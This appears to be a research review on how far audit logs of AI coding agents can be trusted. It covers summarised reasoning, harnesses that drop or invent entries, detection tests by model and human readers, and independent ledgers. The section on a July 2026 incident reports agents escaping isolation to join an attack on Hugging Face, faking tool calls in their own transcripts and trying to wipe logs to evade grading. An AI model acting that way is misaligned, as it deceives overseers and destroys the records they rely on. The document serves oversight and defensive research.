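Displayed summaries can omit much of a model's reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning of several Claude models was about five times as long as the displayed summary. In the paper's wider comparison, one summary kept remarks about formatting but none of the mathematics.

Ordinary coding records contain even less. In the SWE-chat collection of developers' sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning entries in only 670 of 5,851 sessions. Their median length was 40 characters, the length of "Checking disk space before the clean-up." They consider such short entries consistent with summaries rather than full reasoning. An auditor could learn from an entry this short what the agent was about to do, but it has little room for the alternatives the agent rejected or the rules it considered.

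A summary can change the impression a text gives. Li and colleagues warn that summarizing may remove hesitation, changes of direction and self-correction, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, though they didn't test this. In the backup case, "considered moving the backup, then deleted it" could summarize either a careful comparison of the two options or a single passing remark.

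Companies have reasons to withhold a model's raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could use it to train their own models, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning from their internal models with the evaluator METR under agreed terms.

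### Using written reasoning in an audit

An auditor can use the original reasoning to establish what the model wrote and when. Suppose an agent's reasoning mentions moving a backup, and the agent then deletes the backup. If a reliable harness saved the text before the deletion, the auditor can show that the option of moving the backup had already come up. That would contradict a later claim that nothing in the run had suggested an alternative. An auditor who has only a summary must also trust the summarizer to have reported this accurately.

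Incriminating text in a model's reasoning is a useful lead, but it is not conclusive, because a model can write down a consideration that has little effect on what it does. If the reasoning contained the sentence "The engineer would refuse, so I won't ask," the auditor would have good reason to investigate whether the agent had deliberately bypassed approval, and to look for similar sentences in other runs.

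Reasoning that never mentions the approval rule is much weaker evidence, because the model may have overlooked the rule or been influenced by it without saying so. The auditor can check whether the prompt contained the rule, but not whether the model took it into account. Whether a model mentions an influence may also depend on the type of influence. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

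Researchers can detect unmentioned influences in hint experiments because they planted the hint and know how the model answered without it. An auditor can use the same method if she still has the prompt and access to the same model. If she suspects that a warning about low disk space prompted the deletion, she could run the task 50 times with the warning and 50 times without it, in a copy of the system where no real data is at risk. If the agent deleted the backup in 40 runs with the warning and five without, the warning would clearly make deletion more likely, regardless of the written reasoning. This still wouldn't prove that the warning was decisive on 12 March, since the agent sometimes deletes the backup without it. She also can't test a possible cause unless she has thought of it.

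A record kept outside the harness could confirm that the agent deleted the backup, but not why. Li and colleagues propose that anyone drawing conclusions from written reasoning should specify which version of it they examined and mark each step of the inference as supported, unsupported or assumed. In the backup case, the auditor could mark "the reasoning mentioned moving the backup before the deletion" as supported by the original text. Unless she had run further tests, she would have to mark "the agent deleted the backup because space was short" as assumed, even if the model had given that reason.

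## Can a careful reader tell that a record has been curated?

An auditor with only the harness's record might still notice a missing step or an unsupported claim. Dai and colleagues tested how often readers do, using records whose true history they knew. Their most reliable reader flagged about half of the altered records. Another flagged far more, but also flagged two in five of the unaltered records.

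### False entries and missing tool calls

The reader tests matter because most auditors have nothing else to rely on. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks and found no writer other than the harness in any of them. They also graded the session records separately from any audit log. Fourteen frameworks either kept no durable session record or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation. All sixteen have public source code, so the audit does not cover closed products such as Claude Code.

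The team then modified aider, one of these harnesses, to falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph that the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and that every test passed. These are the 28 false records mentioned earlier that passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

Unmodified SWE-agent left the gaps described earlier. GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls over 28 runs, and 37 of them, across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because several calls arrived in one reply, and 14 because they included a setting it doesn't accept. The other two remain unexplained. The gaps came from the software's behavior, not from a choice by GPT-5.5.

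The size of the gap still depended on the model, because some models send more calls that SWE-agent rejects. By a slightly stricter count, SWE-agent produced misleading records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. An auditor who used these records to compare how often the models made faulty calls would undercount those calls, by a different amount for each model.

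### Right answers with overstated evidence

For the reader tests, five harnesses each attempted 14 coding tasks twice, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Each task had a known fault in its code. Three models then served as examiners. For each of the 140 runs, an examiner received the harness's record, the output of the failing test from before the run, and the final changes to the code. The benchmark's software supplied the last two, so the harness had no control over them. The examiner had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault, say whether the agent had fixed it, and cite passages as evidence.

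Examiners also had to label each cited passage as corroborated or as only the agent's narration. Dai and colleagues compared these labels with a mechanical rule based on who wrote the passage. In one record, a tool result confirmed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent wrote in its next message that all checks passed. Under the rule, the tool result is corroborated and the agent's message is narration.

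| Examiner | Runs in which it named the fault | Citations it called corroborated | Citations corroborated under the rule | Citations of text from outside the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 16% |

The examiners overstated the corroborated share of their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points, even under a generous rule that accepted tool output that had reached the record through the harness. The last column counts only text that the harness did not write.

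The records helped the examiners find faults. When they had only the final code, they named the fault in 3 to 17 percent of runs. But the overstated labels would give an auditor too much confidence in the answers. An examiner might correctly identify a bug and then cite the agent's claim to have tested the fix as though the record confirmed the test.

The exact percentages depend on how the answers and citations were judged. Three models graded the answers against a key, with the majority deciding, and Claude's score ranged from 72 to 97 percent depending on the grader. One of the graders was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was also an examiner. The order of the three examiners stayed the same. As a check on the citation rule, human volunteers labeled 100 passages and agreed with it on 82. They called seven passages narration that the rule had called corroborated, and did the reverse only once, so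 stricter labels would probably widen the gap. (They couldn't find the other ten passages in the records.)

Before running GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude would again overstate its evidence in the new data, and it did, by 30 points.

### Spotting an altered record

An examiner can name a fault in the code without noticing that someone has changed the record. To test whether examiners notice such changes, Dai and colleagues made altered copies of 115 records. A script deleted a message from 46 copies, changed one in 28 and added one to 41. Clumsy edits, such as a duplicated timestamp, could have made the altered copies easy to spot. The team therefore kept fixing the script until Claude Sonnet 5, when shown both versions of a record, picked the altered one only 57.5 percent of the time, close to chance.

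The examiners then read single copies and judged whether each had been altered. Twenty human volunteers did the same. Three people judged each copy, the majority decided, and nobody saw both versions of the same record. The table shows how often each reader flagged a copy as altered.

| Reader | All altered copies | Clean copies | Deleted message | Changed message | Added message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
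| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini looks like the best reader only if one ignores its false alarms, the clean records that it flagged. A reader that flagged every record would catch every alteration but wouldn't help an auditor tell altered records from clean ones. Where the alterations were smallest, Gemini flagged 97 percent of the altered copies and 83 percent of the clean ones, so much of its apparent skill was a general tendency to flag records.

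False alarms matter even more when alterations are rare. Suppose ten of an auditor's 1,000 records have been altered. At the rates in the table, Claude would flag about five altered records and 51 clean ones, while Gemini would flag about nine altered records and 413 clean ones. The auditor would have to investigate about 56 records to find five alterations with Claude, or about 422 to find nine with Gemini.

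Claude was about nine times as likely to flag an altered copy as a clean one, so a flag from Claude is fairly strong evidence. Gemini was only twice as likely. But a copy that Gemini passes is less likely to have been altered than one that Claude passes. Gemini passed 15 percent of the altered copies and 58 percent of the clean ones, whereas Claude passed 51 percent and 95 percent. Which reader is better therefore depends on whether the auditor can follow up hundreds of flags.

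Many false alarms came from placeholders that the researchers had substituted for repeated text in SWE-agent's records to save space. Gemini flagged 18 of the 20 clean SWE-agent records. Real logs also contain shortened outputs and automatic notices, which can look like tampering to a reader who doesn't know the format.

The human volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so professional auditors might do better. A determined forger might also be harder to catch than the script. Some of the script's edits changed a failed test to a passed one but left the error details in place, so an attentive reader could notice the contradiction.

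### Why a missing message is harder to notice

Every reader in the table caught a larger share of the added messages than of the deleted ones. An added message can conflict with the rest of the record, for example by reporting a test whose output appears nowhere or mentioning a file that the agent never opened. Deleting a message can remove the contradiction along with the evidence, and may leave exactly the record that a shorter honest run would have produced. The same-records lemma then applies, and no amount of care would help the reader detect the deletion. Some deletions in the test must have left traces, because Claude flagged 39 percent of them, far above its false-alarm rate.

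A second comparison uses the 28 records that aider falsified during its runs and 13 honest ones. Dai and colleagues asked Claude directly whether each record was faithful. Claude called all 14 records with the invented paragraph unfaithful, along with seven of the 14 that lacked a reply and five of the 13 honest ones. The invented paragraph had a visible weakness because it described a test run for which the record had no output. The records that lacked a reply were barely distinguishable from the honest ones.

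DeepSeek's answers were little use for detecting either the invented paragraph or the missing reply. It called 11 of 14 honest records unfaithful, compared with 11 of the records with the invented paragraph and only 8 of the 14 with a missing reply.

Claude could spot the invented paragraph but did not raise the problem unless asked. When the researchers asked it only to explain what had happened in the 14 runs with that paragraph, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time. An auditor who uses a model to summarize a log should therefore ask separately whether the log is faithful, and expect some false alarms.

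### Falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified security flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

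Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way. They found other ways to obtain the flags, but they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured properly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such grader. The belief still gave the agents a reason to falsify their own records, and some developed a way to make a transcript show one tool call while a different one ran.

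Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. In one, the recorded output was a word that identified it as fake. The false text existed before the transcript was saved, so sealing the transcript would have preserved it.

The figure of 96 is a minimum. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out, because more skillful falsification would be harder to see. Dai and colleagues could calculate what share of alterations a reader caught because they had made the alterations themselves. Nobody can calculate that share for the Hugging Face transcripts, because the investigators had no list of the alterations to check their findings against.

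The agents made the investigation easier by writing openly about tampering in their reasoning. At least 20 percent of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering. The technique also required preparatory steps that remained visible in the transcript. An agent that prepared the falsification elsewhere and never wrote about it would have left much less evidence.

The investigators could estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' message board separately recorded some of the same events. They drew 100 messages at random, looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one, and estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because automatic resets had erased recent entries. Some agents tried to trigger these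 resets on purpose, although Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any had succeeded by July 13, the end of the period they investigated. A gap left by a deliberate reset could therefore look the same as one left by a routine reset.

### Using a participant as the analyst

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran this model, and nearly all the rest ran an internal OpenAI model.

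The investigators' analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent's transcript it was reading, so the investigators worry that its summaries made the agents' reasoning and deception look better than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol selected many of the anecdotes in the published account, and the investigators could not always read enough of a transcript to verify those anecdotes.

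Wijk and colleagues could not rule out deliberate deception either. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading the transcripts might have made such cooperation more salient to it. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed any. They checked samples by hand, but the analysts had produced well over a thousand pages. They also argue that without AI help they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

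### OpenAI's control over the investigation

The terms of access are open to criticism, and the investigators themselves disclosed much of the evidence for that criticism. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and supplied the transcripts. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the internal model that had done most of the hacking. The agreed questions did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

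OpenAI also influenced the published text. It could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. According to Wijk and colleagues, their private report to the company included over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so others appear there as paraphrases. They edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

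The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They acknowledge that this affected some judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

These terms gave OpenAI, the company being audited, a say in what the audit report included and how it was worded. That does not show that OpenAI used its influence to mislead. It invited the investigators back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But outside readers cannot compare the paraphrases with the original reasoning, which is some of the best evidence of why the agents acted as they did. That evidence would have been easier to check if the investigators had been allowed to publish the excerpts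 or deposit them with a third party.

### Would a second AI reader help?

One possible precaution is to have a second model check the first one's work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a way to judge how much independence this adds. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence undetected. The lowest of the three is the audit's overall grade, because strength in one respect does not make up for weakness in another.

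| Grade | Control of the auditor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party reviews itself | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Logs that the provider controls and the agent cannot alter |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited party pays | Logs sealed with a hash that an outside witness holds |
| 3 | An auditor that another party appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights | Records from protected hardware designed to prevent false entries as well |

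Shared components include the model family, training data, tools and hosting. A monitor that runs the same model as the audited agent gets 0 on this scale. A person who repeats an important check without relying on the model gets 3 for that check.

The reason for grading components is that related models may fail together. Suppose a weakness common to a model family makes all its members miss a certain alteration with probability $\gamma$. When that weakness plays no part, each reader misses the alteration independently with probability $q$. The probability that $k$ readers from the family all miss it is

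$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)q^k.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.15 and $q$ is 0.2, one reader misses the alteration with probability 0.32, and two readers from the same family both miss it with probability 0.18. Adding more readers from that family cannot bring the probability that all of them miss it below 0.15. Two readers from different families, each missing it independently with probability 0.32, would both miss it with probability 0.10.

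Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If the misses of $n$ readers have correlation $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent readers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten readers are worth 1.8, and no panel is worth more than two.

There is little data for choosing realistic values for the formulas. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure is an estimate, not a measured rate, and it depends on two assumptions: that 90 percent of a same-family auditor's misses come from shared causes, and that an internal team reports a fault with probability 0.6.

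Choosing a different family may also help less than the example suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families were worth roughly two independent votes. In their model, they assume that readers with no shared components miss things independently, but acknowledge that some cases are hard for everyone. In a software experiment they describe, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

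The tests by Dai and colleagues show no consistent effect of having a model examine runs by its own model family. Claude named the fault in 91 percent of Claude runs and 83 percent of DeepSeek runs, while DeepSeek named it in 81 percent of Claude runs and 69 percent of DeepSeek runs. Both did worse on the DeepSeek runs, so something about those runs probably mattered more than whether the examiner came from the same family. However, the tests concerned faults in code and did not measure whether related models overlook the same alterations.

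A more basic obstacle to finding omissions is that all the readers share the same log. If SWE-agent drops a tool call and leaves no trace, every reader will miss it, whether Claude, DeepSeek or a person, because they all have the same incomplete record. The correlation between their errors is then 1, and a panel of any size does no better than one reader. A second reader can still catch something in the log that the first overlooked, such as an error message beside a supposedly passed test.

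Most of the analysis in the Hugging Face investigation would rank near the bottom of the component scale, because an OpenAI model was reading the transcripts of OpenAI models. The low rank doesn't cast doubt on a plainly falsified tool call that a person has checked, but it makes the lack of subtler findings less reassuring, because the model might have missed such cases or failed to report them.

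A grade for evidence also doesn't measure how much of the activity the evidence covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that recorded the contents of web addresses. At 74 addresses, it stopped reading at exactly the software's size limit, so it may have captured only the first part of each page. A hash of that part would still be valid. They therefore recommend noting in every important record whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was excluded and why. This would help a reader notice a declared gap, but if the harness fills in this information, the reader still depends on it to include the gap.

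## Does recording outside the audited system solve the problem?

An auditor can compare the harness's record of a run with one kept by an independent recorder. The comparison can reveal omissions and false entries that a careful reading of the harness's record alone would miss. But it covers only the events that reach the recorder, and the auditor has to trust whoever operates the recorder.

### Where a recorder can sit

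When the agent in the earlier example deleted a backup, the harness sent a prompt to the model, the model returned a command, and the harness ran it. A recorder could be placed at several points along this path.

| Position | What it records | What it leaves out | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between harness and model | The prompts, the model's replies, and the results the harness sends back | Whether a command really ran, and anything the harness never sends to the model | The operator |
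| Operating system | The commands that ran, the files that changed, and whether a command failed | What the model read and wrote, and actions on other machines | The operator, or the company that hosts the machine |
| Gateway to outside services | Each request that passes through it | Local actions, and requests that take another route | Often another team at the operator's firm |
| Model provider | Its own copy of the prompts and replies | Anything that never appears in a prompt or reply | The provider |
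| Counterparty, the service that receives a request | The request and what the service did in response | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The counterparty |

A recorder outside the audited system is safer than one inside the harness. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents and found that all of them enforced file-access rules with the same privileges they used to process input. A recorder with those privileges would have the same weakness, because an attacker who took over the agent could also change the records.

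*Notarized Agents* (2026) also argues against relying on an operator-run proxy, a program that passes messages along and can keep copies of them. It proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt, which neither the agent nor its operator can forge, even with full control of the agent's software. The agent's owner later collects the receipts and checks the signatures against a register of services. The paper compares this to a tracking tag, whose location comes from nearby iPhones that the tag's owner doesn't control.

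An outside storage company that held the backup could issue a receipt for the deletion, but there would be no receipt if the backup was on the operator's own disk, because no outside party took part.

The best place to record also depends on which claim the auditor wants to test. In Zhao's email example, the gateway's record of deliveries could not replace the authorization server's record of approvals. Agents often keep the record of approvals themselves, so a firm that added only a gateway would still have no independent evidence that a person had approved an email.

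### Two forerunners

Computer scientists worked on similar problems long before AI agents existed. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose computers belong to different owners. Each computer logs the messages it sends and receives. When two computers exchange a message, each gives the other a signed hash of its log. If one later deletes the message from its log, the log will no longer match the hash the other holds.

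Any computer in the network can request another's log and replay it. It feeds the logged inputs into a clean copy of the software and checks whether the same messages come out. If they don't, the logged computer has departed from its program, and anyone can repeat the check.

PeerReview exposes a fault only after the fault has affected a correctly working computer, so two faulty computers can hide a message that only they exchanged. If a computer ignores messages, the others can only suspect it, because a slow network would look the same. Replay also can't show whether information from outside the network is true. The paper's example is a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. To detect this, an auditor would need something like a second station or a satellite image.

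*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea to software that its users can't modify or inspect. Suppose Alice pays Bob to run a program on his computer. Bob runs it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, while a monitor logs every network message and every event whose timing could affect the program. Alice keeps the signed hashes that arrive with Bob's messages. Later she asks for the log, checks it against the hashes, and replays it on her own copy of the program.

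Alice doesn't need to trust Bob's monitor. If Bob changes the log, it won't match her hashes. If he has instead changed the program in a way that affects its messages, the replay will fail, because her copy can't produce the messages his computer sent.

Researchers tested log replay on the online game Counterstrike, and it detected all 26 cheats they had downloaded from the internet. An auditor can save time by replaying only parts of the log, but a fault in a skipped part could permanently change the program's state without showing up in later parts.

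Both methods work better for a harness than for a model. An auditor with a clean copy of the harness could replay a run using the model's recorded replies. But the replies would be outside inputs, like the weather station's report, so the replay wouldn't show whether they were accurate.

Replay would not have revealed the fault in SWE-agent either, the harness that dropped tool calls from its records. The clean copy used for replay would be the released version, which would reject the same replies and write the same incomplete record. An auditor could still find the missing calls by comparing the record with the log of network messages, which would contain them.

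### Reconciling a ledger with the record

Dai and colleagues make this comparison without replaying the run. They keep a ledger outside the harness and record to it at two points that the harness can't avoid. A proxy copies every request to the model and every reply. A second recorder, on the machine where the agent works, logs every process start and file change. The ledger is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest entry. Another program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, which exposes any later edit to the file.

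A script then splits the ledger and the record into units. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. Let $L$ be the units in the ledger and $R$ the units in the record. In outline, the script reports

$$\text{omissions} = L \setminus R, \qquad \text{additions} = R \setminus (L \cup E),$$

where $A \setminus B$ means everything in $A$ that is not in $B$. The set $E$ contains exemptions, such as messages that the harness legitimately writes in its record without sending them to the model. If someone rewrites an entry, the new wording appears as an addition because the ledger doesn't contain it. Dai and colleagues call the search for omissions the query and the search for additions the reverse check.

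One of the SWE-agent runs shows how the query works. The model sent three tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply, and the model then sent a single call. The ledger contained all four messages in this exchange, but the record contained only the last two. The query takes the units in the refused reply and reports those that appear nowhere in the record. This is how the researchers discovered that SWE-agent was dropping calls, a fault they had not set out to find.

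The reverse check looks for text from aider that has no counterpart in the ledger. In the runs where the team made aider add an invented paragraph about passing tests, the ledger contained the model's real reply but not the added paragraph, so the check reported it.

### How many alterations the comparison found

In most of Dai and colleagues' tests, a script made one change to a copy of a real record, and the checks had to detect it. "Clean" records are ones nobody altered.

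| Records tested | Alterations reported | Clean records the reverse check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider runs that wrote a false record | 28 of 28 | Not part of this test |
| First set, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Held-out set, read one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 after more exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
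| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

An auditor normally has a single record and no original to compare it with, so the last three rows are the most relevant. The held-out set came from runs that the team had not used to write its rules for splitting records into units. The checks found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. Of the five missed fabrications, three repeated text already in the ledger, and two were in parts of the record that the rules don't cover, such as a user's prompt.

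The number of false alarms depended heavily on the exemptions. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. SWE-agent's final tool result, which the harness saves but never sends back to the model, caused 27 of these flags. The researchers had already exempted final results for one harness. After they extended that exemption to two more harnesses and added two exemptions for other quirks of cline and aider, the reverse check flagged only one clean record.

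Exemptions added after reading the records may fit only those records, so Dai and colleagues froze all the rules and exemptions before the GPT-5.5 runs. On the new records, the reverse check raised no false alarms and the two checks together found 64 of 66 alterations, so the exemptions worked beyond the records that had prompted them. The reverse check also flagged all 199 clean records when the team compared each one with the ledger from a different task, so the rules weren't too lenient to flag anything.

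False entries can also go unnoticed wherever the rules make an exemption. The checks missed only one rewrite in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. It changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool result, which the rules exempted.

The query flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, but these were real omissions by SWE-agent. Tool calls were missing from 19 records, so the query did not find every omission. It also flagged six clean records from the harness cline. Nobody had altered them, but cline had shortened long file contents that the model had received in full.

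The researchers reached the figure of 52 of 56 only after changing how they decoded the database export from opencode, one of the two harnesses. The scoring script they had registered in advance couldn't read that export properly and counted only three of opencode's eight omissions, which would make the total 47 of 56. With the new decoding, the same query found all eight.

Even so, these results are far better than those of the readers who had only the records. The most reliable of those readers caught about half of the alterations. The tests covered only five harnesses and short coding tasks, with runs of at most seven minutes, and a script made most of the alterations. In a separate test, an attacker who knew the rules found one gap, which the team later repaired.

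### A false sentence can appear in both accounts

The ledger can prove that the model wrote a sentence, but not that the sentence is true. The reverse check caught aider's invented paragraph because the model had never written it. But if a model wrote "All tests pass" without running any tests, the sentence would be in both the ledger and the record, and neither check would report it. To find the error, an auditor would have to notice in the other part of the ledger that no test process had started.

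The harness can also put false information into the ledger by sending it to the model. Dai and colleagues built this case by adding code to a harness to change a failing test's output to a pass before the model received it. The harness saved the false result, and the ledger contained it too, because the proxy copies whatever the harness sends to the model.

The operating system provided the contrary evidence. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, which is normally zero for success and nonzero for failure. The altered output reported a pass, but the exit code from the test process still showed a failure. The harness had a failing result to change in 11 of 14 runs, and comparing its output with the exit codes exposed all 11. The same comparison raised no false alarms in 14 runs with an honest harness.

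The model fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged from the record alone that the fault remained. When the researchers also gave it the ledger, it concluded both times that the model had fixed the fault. Two runs are too few to show a general pattern, but they show that more evidence can lead a reader to a worse answer if the same false statement appears in all of it.

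Giving a reader the ledger also did little to help in ordinary runs. In the first set, it changed how often the three model examiners correctly named the fault by at most two percentage points. Most of the passages they cited from the ledger were the agent's own words. The researchers did not ask the examiners to look for alterations using the ledger, so it might help more with that task. The high detection rates came from mechanical comparison, and an auditor shouldn't expect them from a model that only reads both files.

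### Who controls the recorder?

Dai and colleagues designed their ledger to catch a dishonest harness, but it relies on the operator not to tamper with it. Programs that write to the ledger can add entries but can't change or delete them. The operator owns the database, though, and could remove that restriction or erase the whole table.

Whether a recorder is independent of the harness depends on its setup. In the first runs, both recorders used the same database account and the harness inherited the login details, so it could have inserted entries that appeared to come from the operating-system recorder. None of the five harnesses did. For the later GPT-5.5 runs, the team gave each recorder a separate account and confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy. No connection bypassed the proxy in any of the 84 runs.

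*Proof of Execution* (2026), another proposal for recording agents' actions, also assumes that the recorder's signing key stays inside the trusted part of the system. If the audited party obtained the key, it could sign entries itself, and a valid signature would no longer show that the recorder had written them.

A copy that the operator doesn't hold gives better protection. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and both checks gave the same findings on the copies as on the ledger. An auditor could therefore detect an operator who had rewritten the ledger's model traffic.

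Outside records aren't always available. In the later runs with cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. All 426 matched, but the other 158 couldn't be checked against an outside copy. Dai and colleagues tested one provider, and another might keep fewer copies or none.

The provider's copies also can't confirm what happened on the operator's machine. In the test with the altered results, a provider's copy would contain the same false pass, because the harness had sent it to the model. An operator who controlled both the harness and the operating-system log could also change the exit code. Everything the auditor received would then be consistent, and the failure could be shown only by running the tests again or by using a recorder that the operator didn't control.

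Whether a recorder is independent therefore depends on whose conduct the auditor is checking. An operator can reasonably use its own proxy to check a harness that another company wrote, but a customer who suspects the operator needs a record from someone else, such as the model provider. If the provider is under investigation, its copies are not independent evidence either. This was the case in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI both supplied the models and ran the tests. The services that the agents contacted would have been a more independent source.

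A counterparty might lose its records or have reasons to misreport what it received. Two parties could also agree to keep a request secret, like the faulty computers in PeerReview that hide a message from everyone else. Receipts are most useful when the counterparty has no reason to help the agent's operator, or when a third party holds another record of the same event.

### Actions that never reach the recorder

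Suppose the agent uses a browser on another machine to delete a backup through a storage company's website. A log of processes and files on the agent's own machine would not show the deletion. The proxy would have a record of the tool calls that controlled the browser, and the storage company would have a record of the deletion itself. An auditor who had only the operating-system log could wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

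Designers of recording systems differ widely in how complete they claim their records are. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from the goals of their flight recorder. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* claims complete records, but that claim holds only if no action can bypass the architecture's decision points.

*Proof of Execution* explicitly assumes that the record is complete. Every lasting change and every outside effect within a declared boundary should have an entry, which the recorder seals before the change takes effect. If the recorder wrote the entry afterwards, a crash could leave the change unrecorded. The paper allows for the assumption to fail with probability $\epsilon$.

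Even a small $\epsilon$ matters over a long run. Suppose it applies separately to each action and equals 0.001. The probability that a run of 1,000 actions has at least one missing entry is

$$1 - (1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

According to the paper, $\epsilon$ depends on practical matters such as how well the operator manages credentials and connects the recorder to the software, rather than on cryptography. An operator would therefore have to estimate it by testing, for instance by carrying out known actions and counting how many appear in the log.

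A declared boundary is also more useful than a general promise of completeness because it tells the auditor what to test. If the boundary covers all email and file changes, she can try to send an email or change a file without creating an entry. She also knows that the log can't support a claim about phone calls or web uploads.

### Records lost in the recorder, and what recording costs

A recorder can also lose entries that reach it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that checks an agent's actions before running them and logs each step. The log was complete when actions came one at a time, but it lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once.

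| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Some of the surviving lines were damaged, and the software skipped these without warning. Jing fixed the losses by making the programs take turns and confirm that each entry had reached the disk. After that, no entries disappeared in repeated tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder similarly sends all entries through a single writer, even when several tools finish at the same time.

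Lost entries can lead to false findings of fabrication as well as gaps. If the ledger loses a message from the model but the harness's record still contains it, the reverse check will report the message as an addition. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the harness fabricated it. If both accounts lose the message, the comparison won't reveal the loss. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the recorder works under a realistic load, and shouldn't assume that the ledger is right whenever the two accounts disagree.

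The measured overhead of recording is mostly modest. The figures below come from different systems and workloads, so they don't show which system is most efficient.

| System | Added delay | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy of Dai and colleagues | About 1 millisecond per model call (median) | 1.08 times the size of the records at minimum, 2.78 times in practice |
| Flight recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds per event (median) | 512 bytes per event |
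| Checks before each action, with tamper-evident records (Nian and colleagues) | 8.3 milliseconds (median) | Not given |
| Accountable virtual machine running Counterstrike | About 5 milliseconds of network delay, and a 13% lower frame rate | 148 MB per hour |

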